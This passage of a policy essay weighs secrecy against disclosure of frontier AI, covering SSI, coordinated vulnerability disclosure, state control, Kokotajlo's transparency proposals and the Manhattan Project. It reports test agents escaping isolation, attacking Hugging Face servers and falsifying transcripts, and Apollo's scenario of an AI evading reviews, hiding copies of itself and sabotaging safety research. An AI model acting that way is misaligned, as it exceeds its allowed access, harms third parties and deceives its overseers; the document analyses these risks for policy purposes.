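The rumours began in early August, when Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to launch its first model that month. Later that month Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in SSI, said he had just gained access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. Casado did not name the model, but 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) named SSI as its most likely developer. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a University of Toronto researcher had tried a model from an anonymous company and marvelled that it knew everything he had written in 15 years. The supposed breakthrough was continual learning. Today's models hold new information only for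 the length of a conversation, whereas this one would update its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as it read.

By 14 November 2026, SSI had still released no model, product, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). In August, FutureSearch had put the chance of SSI showing anything in 2026 at 38%. It then lowered the figure to 8%, and by mid-November to 5%. A podcast remark could matter this much because forecasters had little other evidence. FutureSearch also gave a 42% chance that SSI would still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

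Outsiders cannot tell from this whether SSI had a model in August. If Casado had been using one, a venture capitalist knew about a major advance before any public authority had announced or confirmed it. If the model came from someone else, journalists spent a week writing about the wrong company. Early knowledge could also be worth a lot of money, for example to anyone holding chip shares. Globes suggested that SSI's approach might reduce the number of processors that the AI giants need to buy.

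The evidence is mixed on whether silence keeps commercial pressure away. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross, then the chief executive, left for Meta. Globes reported in August 2026 that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. SSI has a regular for-profit structure (Business Day, *OpenAI cofounder's safety-minded AI start-up raises $1bn*, 2024), so its protection from investors seems to depend mainly on their patience and on Sutskever's willingness to keep saying no.

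### Sutskever's second thoughts

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight for superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of the market's "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs, and in coming out only when ready. But he gave two reasons why SSI might change course. Superintelligence might take a long time, and he guessed that a system that can learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He also saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world.

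He argued that people have to see powerful AI to understand it. Reading an essay about future AI may be interesting, but it doesn't compare with watching an AI do what the essay describes. Over the previous year, he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", although he hedged about how far this would change SSI's plans. He thought that even most people who work on AI can't imagine what is coming. He predicted that once AI begins to feel powerful, companies will become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors will cooperate on it, and governments and the public will want to act.

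If people become more careful when they see a powerful system, a company that hides one delays that caution in everyone except its own staff, which counts against withholding it. Governments would start working on their response only at launch, perhaps years after they could have started.

Patel also objected that flying became safer, and serious bugs in the Linux operating system became harder to find, mostly because people used planes and Linux, noticed failures and corrected them. Patel could not see why superintelligence would be an exception. Sutskever replied that he imagined a gradual release even after a straight shot, so the only question was what to release first.

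A company that withheld a system until it was ready could still expand access gradually, starting with a hundred users and adding more each month. This would catch some faults before they reached millions of people, but it would not make the advance itself gradual. The first hundred users would meet the whole jump in capability on the first day, and governments, markets and rivals would have to react as soon as word got out. OpenAI's policy of releasing successively stronger models at least tries to make both access and the advance gradual.

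### Who decides that a system is ready

A plan to wait until a system is ready needs some way to tell when it is ready. SSI's website has long offered little more than a mission statement and a recruitment page, as 机器之心 noted, so outsiders don't know what tests a system would have to pass. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever* quotes Sutskever's 2024 description of the order of work. He said SSI had "identified a mountain", and that reaching the top would change everything known about AI. Only then would "the most important superintelligence safety work" take place.

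On this account, the most important safety work begins when the dangerous capability already exists. The founders might reasonably answer that they can't study a kind of system nobody has built, and that this is when they'd want no customers waiting. But withholding the system would also leave the decision about whether it is ready to about 50 people who have spent years on it and who mostly stand to gain from its success. OpenAI had far more people and experience, and its tests still missed its long-running model's sandbox escape.

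Sutskever's idea of superintelligence makes readiness even harder to judge. He compared it to a very bright 15-year-old who is eager to work and knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error. If the system does much of its learning after release, laboratory tests can examine it only before that learning happens. Eliabayev, an expert, told Globes that there was no proof SSI's model would be safer than others, and that constant learning might change its nature in unexpected ways.

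A company could meet part of this objection without publishing anything, by letting in independent evaluators who agree to keep its secrets. SSI has already shown its research to Nvidia, so it would find it hard to argue that this is too risky. A safety institute has less use for commercial secrets than a chip company does, and it has no hardware to sell. The evaluators could say whether the company's tests were any good, but they could not prepare the rest of the world for the result because they would have agreed not to discuss it.

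### Letting defenders go first

Selective access has a good precedent in computer security. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in, say, a web browser tells the browser's maker privately and sets a date on which she will publish it. If she published immediately, attackers could use the flaw before the maker had written a fix. If she told nobody, the flaw would remain and somebody else might eventually find it. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for such flaws, gives software makers 90 days to fix them. If the maker releases a fix in that time, Project Zero normally waits 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users can install it. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports for many companies, normally allows 45 days.

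A model that can find flaws in most of the world's software is like a huge number of vulnerability reports arriving at once. The people who maintain browsers, operating systems and banking software need time to work through them before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic acted on this reasoning when it gave Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to everyone.

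There may be just enough time to fix software flaws before downloadable models catch up. Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four months on average, and Project Zero allows 90 days for a fix and 30 more for users to install it, which also comes to about four months. Withholding the model may lengthen the lag somewhat, because rivals can't train on its outputs. But four months is only an average, and hospitals and small businesses often take much longer than 30 days to install updates. Attackers can also compare a program before and after a fix to find the flaw, so each fix puts people who haven't installed it at more risk.

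The comparison with a single software flaw fails because fixing one flaw doesn't stop a model from finding more, and next year's model will find flaws that this year's missed. So a developer has no obvious point at which to declare the repairs finished and release the model. It can choose a date anyway, as Project Zero does, but would have to accept that some of the software would still be vulnerable.

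Coordinated disclosure also works partly because the researcher sets the deadline, which pushes the software maker, who would usually prefer silence, to hurry. An AI company that withholds its own model sets its own deadline and can extend it. It may have honest security reasons for the delay, but the delay also lets it keep using a tool that its competitors lack. Outsiders cannot tell these motives apart. A deadline set by someone else, or at least announced in advance, would make the security reason more believable.

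The company must also decide whom to include in its early-access programme. A single software flaw can be reported to one maker or a handful, but almost anyone with a computer could use help against a model that finds flaws everywhere, and a company can vet only so many partners. It will begin with large firms whose software many people share, which is sensible because a repair to a common operating system protects even users who have never heard of the programme. Those repairs don't fix software written for one water utility or one ministry. A private company therefore decides who gets protection, and the people it leaves out may not find out until an attack.

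The approach also works less well for other dangers. Developers can repair software in days or weeks, but if a model makes it much easier to design a pathogen, the defence may need new vaccines or stockpiles of protective equipment, which take far longer to produce. For job losses or persuasion, no small group of defenders could fix the problem for everyone else.

### Letting the government choose

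Letting a government decide who is protected would answer the complaint that a private company makes that choice. The United States did something like this in mid-2026, when it restricted access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Officials were concerned about the national security risks of the first two models' cyber abilities and wanted time to assess the third, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #77* (2026). In July, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* said the only question about a new model that had recently mattered was whether the administration would permit it.

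Governments have intelligence that companies lack, and in a democracy voters can eventually remove the people in charge. But governments also attack other people's computers, which gives them a reason to keep flaws secret. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for several years and built an attack tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. In 2017 hackers published the tool, and within weeks others used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many computers still lacked it. A government that holds a powerful hacking model might protect its own agencies first and deliberately leave some flaws unfixed.

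Some people want the state to go much further and run or closely protect the development of AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could then compress years of progress into months. That progress would give the country that made it a decisive military advantage. He also thought AI companies' security was far too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights or training methods. He expected the US government to step in by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through something like a defence contract, and the core researchers to move to a secure facility.

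Aschenbrenner also argued that protecting the leading project's secrets would improve safety by giving the project time to be careful. If it is two years ahead, it can spend six months checking its systems and still be first. If a rival has stolen everything and is two months behind, the same six months would put the project four months behind, and its leaders will be tempted to skip the checks. He also thought that a superintelligence was too dangerous to leave to the chief executive of a startup, and that an established chain of command would be safer.

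In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. It recommended long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the government's top defence priority for the supplies they would need. The original Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb, was secret, but the Commission did not specify how secret the new programme should be. Its recommendation is for money and speed, which a government could provide while telling the public a good deal about what it had built.

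Aschenbrenner's security argument is convincing, but only as a case for guarding the weights and training methods. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole system at once, and a private company may well need the state's help to prevent that. Preventing theft doesn't require hiding that the system exists or what it can do. Disclosing those facts would give rivals some information, as Sutskever pointed out, but much less than a theft would. The extra time doesn't make anyone careful, either. A project that believes it is in a race for military supremacy might use a two-year lead to try to get three years ahead.

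A state project would have more oversight than SSI does. Members of congressional intelligence committees can ask questions under clearance, and inspectors general can investigate. But they would depend on the project's own staff for nearly everything they knew, and they couldn't show the evidence to an independent researcher who could judge whether the safety tests made sense. In *AI 2027*, the officials who know about the system end up deferring to it when they were supposed to be overseeing it. Allied governments would know roughly as little as the public, and might first learn what the system could do when the United States used it.

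## The case for disclosing progress without releasing the model

A company can tell outsiders what its best internal system can do without letting them use it. People who favour this think the public and the authorities need the information early, but access can wait until the system is safe to release. A company that keeps a model in-house for a year could still publish the model's test scores every month, explain what its staff use the model for, and let a few outside experts examine it.

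Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball made early proposals of this kind in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also called for more transparency.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In April 2025 Kokotajlo made a fuller case in the AI Futures Project essay where he guessed at a gap of three to nine months. He predicted that a company that built AGI would keep it secret for some months by default. Only a few closed-off teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know what the newest systems could do.

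Kokotajlo expected the leaders to tell the White House too, even if they were acting in bad faith. If they did not tell the president and an employee spoke out, the president might shut the project down. A president who had known from the start would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor.

Under this secrecy, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was aligned, meaning it had the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide what to do. In Kokotajlo's examples, they would have to decide whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagreed, and whether to redesign the AI so that people could monitor its thoughts, if doing so would take a lot of time and make it less capable. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each one might leak.

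Such a small group could easily miss something. Kokotajlo distinguished failures that people can notice and fix from failures that lead the system to stop people from fixing them. Even one failure of the second kind could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its overseers and they have given it wide access. He compared AI developers with the engineers at SpaceX, who have detailed simulations based on well-understood physics and still lose rockets. The engineers then find the fault and try again. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting a system's goals, and if a system hides its fault, they have no visible failure to investigate.

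Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned system that its overseers believed to be aligned. His rough percentages don't clearly support this. He assigned 45% to the five types of misalignment he defines and 50% to two numbered types he never explains, for a total of only 95%.

If the system turned out to be aligned, the people in charge would have unprecedented power and could order it to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also imagined a less dramatic failure, in which the leaders worry that they would be tried for earlier reckless decisions if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid that.

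So secrecy looks dangerous whether or not the company aligns its system. Anyone who defends secrecy has to believe that a few dozen people can check the system properly and that their bosses will behave well afterwards.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he expected it to cause an intense race, which someone who cut corners on safety would win. He also thought the best protection against bad people seizing power was for good people to build AGI first. By 2025 he believed that rivals would race about as hard without openness, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. By then he saw more options between publishing a model's weights and telling nobody about it. He favored a compromise in which the company shows the public what its systems can do and how it makes its hardest decisions, but keeps the weights away from terrorists.

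He proposed several commitments for companies, some of which governments could make compulsory:

- Chief executives would say publicly that training AGI in secret is unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
- Once its systems reached certain benchmark scores, a company would keep a public leaderboard of its best internal results.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model that the company was still using internally.
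- The company would publish a safety case, a document arguing that it is not endangering the public, and keep it up to date. Employees could criticise it online without asking permission.

Giving the researchers access goes beyond disclosure and amounts to a limited release, though a very large one. Kokotajlo expected 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to go into studying the models and checking the safety case, and much of that increase would come from this access. Ten thousand researchers would outnumber a few dozen insiders by a few hundred to one, although they would know much less about how the company had built the system. Kokotajlo conceded that the same small group would still make the decisions, and he was less confident in these proposals than in the argument behind them.

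### Harm before release

Kokotajlo was mostly worried about AGI, but a weaker model can also do harm before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, criticised safety policies that focus on testing a model just before launch. That approach suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen, which needs tight security while still in the laboratory.

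METR listed three ways an unreleased model could hurt people. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A company can stop misuse by switching the model off, but thieves can still take the weights from storage.

Disclosure helps with some of these risks more than others. It does little against theft, and METR admitted that keeping a model secret gives it some protection. Disclosure should help more against misuse by staff, because outsiders who know about the model can ask who has access to it, and METR wanted much stronger protection for whistleblowers who might tell them. For a model that acts on its own, outsiders would need to know both how capable it is and what the company lets it do.

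Sometimes just knowing that a model exists protects people. METR gave the example of an internal image model, without the usual safeguards, that can make a realistic photograph of any scene. People who know about it can be suspicious of a shocking picture even if they have never used the model. But a warning about a model that can break into hospital computer systems is less useful to a hospital that doesn't know which of its programs are vulnerable.

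METR also recommended that companies test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, monitor that use, and publish how they decide whether to build a larger model. It didn't ask them to announce every capability immediately. A company could wait until disclosure was safe, as a researcher who finds a software flaw might.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their safeguards turned down. The models ran as agents, meaning they worked through long tasks on their own. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions.

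METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with researchers from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and some joined after recognising that the attack was outside their task. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

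One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to some outside users. But a more capable research model caused most of the damage, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI (2026) first called this a "pre-release model", then clarified a week later that it was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. A safety check tied to a launch date would therefore never have happened. A 2025 proposal by Anthropic would have required companies to publish a system card when they deployed a new model. That requirement would not have covered the prototype either, unless "deployed" included internal use.

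| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents going online without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue | Nothing |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | That an AI agent system did it, but not whose |
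| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the break-in | No more than before |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | That OpenAI's models did it, including an unreleased one |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | How many agents took part, and that OpenAI had missed early signs |

OpenAI told the public only one day after it made the connection, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents escaping their restrictions. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This looks more like poor internal communication than a cover-up, and a company can't disclose what its leaders don't know. If OpenAI had been required to tell someone outside whenever a model got out of a closed test, someone might have made the connection in June.

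Hugging Face, meanwhile, had to investigate without knowing what had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous AI agent system, and eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* noted that the company didn't know which model was behind it, or even whether people could download that model. If OpenAI had disclosed the earlier escapes, Hugging Face would at least have had some idea whom to contact. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said afterwards that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He has a commercial interest in openness, since his company hosts models for others to download, but it had also just been attacked during a secret test.

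Outsiders still depend on OpenAI for much of this history. METR and Redwood's three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could investigate and could redact anything non-public. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the company's response. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only in small ways. This matters for disclosure in general because transcripts are some of the best evidence a company can show.

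According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the break-in that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

### Losing control, or taking it

Before any of this happened, Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had described two much worse ways internal deployment could go wrong. A company could lose control of its AI, or a small group could use AI to gain power over everyone else.

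Losing control begins with a feedback loop in which each AI helps build its successor. Stix and colleagues illustrate how fast this loop could run using algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a given result requires. They assume that efficiency normally improves by a factor of 3 a year. If AIs doing the research raise that factor to 9, the company gets a normal year of progress in six months, because 9 to the power of ½ is 3. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles it. Tripling it would mean a yearly factor of 27, and a normal year of progress would take four months.

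The faster this goes, the less time staff have to examine each new system before they use it to build the next. Stix and colleagues worry that one of these systems might be "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In their example, it happens gradually:

1. A company tells an AI to improve AI research, and the AI does so well that it cuts training costs to a third.
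2. The company gives it more computing power and lets it manage large parts of the work by itself.
3. Rules and reviews slow the AI down. It finds ways around them and gets better results, so training rewards the evasion.
4. It begins to hide what it is doing. It might keep secret copies of itself or sabotage safety research that could expose it.
5. By the time the staff notice, the AI has too much control over the company's systems for them to take it back.

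Outsiders have the best chance of interrupting this just before the company gives the AI more freedom. The company's information is still accurate then, and outsiders who hear of the plan can press the company to test for scheming first. Once the AI has started deceiving the staff, the company's public reports will repeat the deception. Independent evaluators might still catch it, but only if they can test the model themselves rather than rely on records it can alter.

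In the other scenario, a small group could seize power even if the AI doesn't misbehave. If progress comes mostly from better software, outsiders won't see the new data centres or chip orders that might otherwise alert them. An executive and a few trusted researchers keep the newest system for themselves, perhaps for harmless reasons at first, and gradually start using it for their own ends. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or talk. With enough capable AI workers, the group could act without that cooperation, for example by hacking automated weapons or secretly making military AI systems loyal to them.

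To detect this plot, outsiders would have to know who can use the newest system and for what, which a leaderboard would not show. They would have to learn this while the group still needed other people's cooperation. A board member or a legislator could object when an executive first got exclusive access, but knowing would hardly help if the group already controlled the armed forces.

This is why it matters whom the company tells. Stix and colleagues would give detailed information to selected government agencies and to staff with access to the system, but would give the public only minimal or high-level information, partly to avoid encouraging a race. That may be enough to catch a scheming AI. It's a weaker defence against a power grab if Kokotajlo is right that the White House will be part of the small group, because the company would then be informing its own allies. Telling a legislature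 and independent evaluators as well would make a power grab harder, even if the public got few details.

Some of the premises have already come true. Companies use AI in their own research. The Hugging Face agents evaded restrictions and falsified records, though as far as METR could tell they were trying to pass a test. Other premises are still forecasts: an AI that hides its own long-term goals for months, AI research that runs without people, an explosion of progress from software alone, and a coup by a few people with AI workers. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), recorded in late July, Kokotajlo still thought superintelligence was probably only a few years away.

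### Trade secrets and hostile states

Disclosing progress may help a company's competitors, for example by giving their investors a reason to fund the same research. Giving thousands of researchers access to the model would reveal much more, because competitors could train their own models on any leaked outputs.

METR responds that companies can describe a dangerous ability, and what they are doing about it, without explaining how they trained the model. Kokotajlo adds that a safety case doesn't help anyone build AI faster. That argument works well for safety cases but less well for his 10,000 researchers. If every company had to disclose the same things, none would be at a disadvantage to the others, but the whole field might move faster.

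Disclosure might also provoke a foreign government. Kokotajlo himself told 80,000 Hours that governments will eventually see another country's intelligence explosion as a threat to their existence, much like a rival neighbour's nuclear programme. Such a government could use a public leaderboard to decide when to steal a model or attack a data centre.

Kokotajlo replied in 2025 that China would probably find out through spying anyway, as the Soviet Union had done with the Manhattan Project. His group's later and more ambitious policy roadmap, *AI 2040*, imagines the United States and China being extremely open with each other about AI research to prevent a race, according to Lawfare. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* considers who should see algorithmic secrets, who should be able to check what data centres are doing in real time, and how soon others should learn about training runs. Such openness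 would reduce the danger of a surprise, but the two governments would first have to agree to it. Without an agreement, there is a decent case for giving the public general descriptions and keeping the details for people who can protect them.

### Hype and indifference

A company that discloses its own results can choose the flattering ones, or avoid disclosure by not running a test. Kokotajlo's leaderboard would start when a company reached certain scores, so a company that wanted to stay quiet could choose not to run those benchmarks. Users would soon discover what a public model could do, but outsiders can check an internal model only if the company gives them access.

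In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. The companies could not veto the resulting report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not anyone was releasing a model, so it shows that outsiders can examine internal systems without a public release.

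The companies still had a lot of control. Any of them could leave without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its non-public information. They could also remove such information from the report. METR admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither central nor easy to defend, partly because it needed to stay on good terms with the companies. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, the organiser of a similar months-long assessment complained that evaluators have to justify in advance all the information they want to publish.

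Before the Hugging Face break-in, METR tested unreleased models and published a warning about them. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, although they could not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to get worse within months. OpenAI's agents did not do exactly what METR had described, but they came close enough that the warning deserved more attention than it seems to have had.

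Officials reacted much more visibly once there was a victim. Axios reported that by late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. Disclosure may therefore do little until something goes wrong. Its supporters can reply that disclosure doesn't have to alarm everyone to be useful, because a legislator who already wants to act needs evidence that opponents can't dismiss as hype, and an independent test is better evidence than a rumour from inside a company.

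Sutskever's view that people have to see powerful AI to understand it is harder to answer, because a report doesn't let them see the system. A company could partly address this by demonstrating an internal system to legislators while keeping control of it. The legislators would learn more if an independent evaluator chose the tasks, since a company is unlikely to pick the ones its system fails.

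## What secret technology programmes of the past show

People on both sides of the argument about AI secrecy cite the Manhattan Project, but governments have hidden other powerful technologies, sometimes for much longer. The Soviet atomic bomb, a British discovery in cryptography, the Soviet biological weapons programme and the American F-117 stealth aircraft were all secret at first. Declassified documents and memoirs now show fairly well how each secret came out and what it took to keep it.

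### The Manhattan Project

The United States ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 with a workforce far too large to hide. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, gives a peak of 125,310 employees in mid-1944. Turnover was high, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or roughly one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945.

Hardly any Manhattan Project workers knew what they were making. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, only project officials and top scientists understood the goal. When Bill Wilcox, who worked at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would be doing, the interviewer told him only that it was secret.

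The War Department also hid the Manhattan Project's purpose from nearly all of Congress, which funded it. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how congressional leaders put $800 million for the bomb into a 1944 spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) quotes the historian Barton Bernstein, who complained that Edmondson's article on the subject contained errors and mostly repeated what historians already knew.

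*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), written by the under secretary of war in February 1945, supports the outline of the story. It confirms that the money came partly from "Expediting Production" funds and that the secretary had spoken to congressional leaders about a year earlier. By the time of the memo, other members of Congress were restless because constituents had told them about a huge, mysterious building project and they could find out nothing official about it. Congressman Albert Engel threatened to demand an investigation.

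Patterson met Engel and two colleagues and told them that he did not know the nature of the project. He then recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of what the army had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. A legislator could use those figures to check whether the army had paid too much for a road, but not to question whether it should be building an atomic bomb or what it would do with one.

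As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that looked for waste in war spending. He asked the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, where the money was going, but Stimson refused to tell him and Truman gave up. Truman became vice president in January 1945, but the Atomic Heritage Foundation says that he still knew no details of the atomic bomb project when Roosevelt died on 12 April and he became president. Stimson and Groves briefed him on 25 April. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) described a bomb as powerful as 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. The briefing came less than fifteen weeks before the attack on Hiroshima, so the person with the final say over the bomb had far less time to think about it than the people who had built it.

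The Soviet Union, a wartime ally of the United States but already a rival, found out much earlier. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets in 1941 that Britain had decided to research a bomb, within days of the decision. Soviet spies then learned of the Manhattan Project before the FBI did. The historian John Earl Haynes told Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history collection, that Moscow's main source for a couple of years was Britain, because Roosevelt and Churchill had partly merged their programmes. Soviet intelligence had little success in the United States during that time.

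The Manhattan Project's security staff did not realise how badly they had failed. They caught many careless people but missed the more dangerous spies, who were careful. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that they handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. They also investigated Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) notes that the project's internal history, written in 1944, wrongly claimed that agents had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out.

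Journalists also came close to uncovering the Manhattan Project. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press printed a story, reproduced on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, about a "Forbidden City" in New Mexico run by a "2nd Einstein". The city was Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites Wellerstein's view that the army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington. The wider public didn't work out what the project was, partly because wartime censors discouraged newspapers from trying to.

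By 1942 American physicists had begun to hold back papers on uranium and related subjects, including those on the discovery of plutonium, which *Physical Review* printed in 1946 (APS News, 2024). That year Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that papers on nuclear subjects had disappeared. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes how he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His inference was sound, and it required only journals available in a library. His letter probably mattered less than the story suggests, because Soviet intelligence already had reports from Britain by then.

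In June 1945 seven of the project's scientists at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island before using it. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy trust and start an arms race, and that Soviet scientists could repeat the work within a few years however carefully America hid it. The scientists advising Stimson's committee replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The only advance notice Moscow received came on 24 July at the Potsdam conference, when Truman told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Stalin replied casually that he hoped it would be used against Japan (Atomic Archive's *Truman Informs Stalin*).

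Truman announced the bomb on 6 August 1945, after the attack on Hiroshima. Six days later the government released the Smyth Report, a general technical account of the project. Atomic Archive's *The Bomb Goes Public* says that Americans were astounded to learn of a secret operation about as big as the country's car industry. The report was meant to satisfy public curiosity without revealing atomic secrets, but *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by the CIA historian Steury (2005), counts it among the publications that may have helped the Soviets. They also had the advantage of "knowing with absolute certainty that the thing could be made to work", which censorship could not have prevented after Hiroshima.

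Secrecy did benefit the United States. It preserved surprise against Japan, and Germany seems never to have understood how far the Americans had got. German physicists held by the British in a country house were astonished by the news of Hiroshima.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, earlier than American intelligence had expected. Steury observes that predictions by the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had become more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 the office predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and it repeated that estimate five days before the test.

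The supply of uranium looked like the most solid evidence available, so the analysts treated it as a limit on how fast the Soviet programme could go. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own.

They also had evidence that this limit was wrong. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. There was no plausible use for so much pure calcium except to extract uranium metal from ore, and the amount was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The office noticed the contradiction but decided that such a project "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves of uranium ore" and that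 the Soviet programme was therefore going badly. In fact, the Soviets had found usable ore in the Urals.

The Soviets could not hide the explosion itself. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, describes how the Americans found it:

1. On 3 September a US Air Force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch radioactive dust. A Geiger counter then found traces on them. The detection system had already given 111 alerts, all with natural causes.
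2. The Air Force sent up more planes and warned the British, who collected samples north of Scotland. The US Navy found further traces in rainwater.
3. Government scientists and a private contractor analysed the material separately. They concluded that it came from a plutonium bomb and dated the explosion to the last days of August.

The system had been running routinely only since that spring. If the Soviets had been ready a year earlier, they might have kept the test secret for some time.

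On 9 September the CIA's director told Truman that the radioactivity might come from an atomic explosion in Asia, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. Yet on 20 September, three weeks after the test, the director's own Office of Reports and Estimates issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Burr attributes this to how little contact the office had with the CIA's scientific intelligence work.

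Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, partly to keep Moscow from triumphantly announcing it first. He began by saying that Americans were entitled to know about atomic developments as far as national security allowed (Truman Library, 1949). He did not say how the government knew about the explosion or exactly when it had happened. The government kept its detection method from the public for years, but Soviet spies at the British Embassy soon revealed it to Moscow.

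The Soviet leaders had wanted secrecy so that the United States would have no reason to speed up its own weapons programme. When they were found out, they issued a confusing statement. According to the New Zealand newspaper report *Grave Doubts Held*, the statement suggested that foreigners might have noticed large-scale blasting work, and its Russian version claimed that the Soviet Union had possessed the bomb since 1947.

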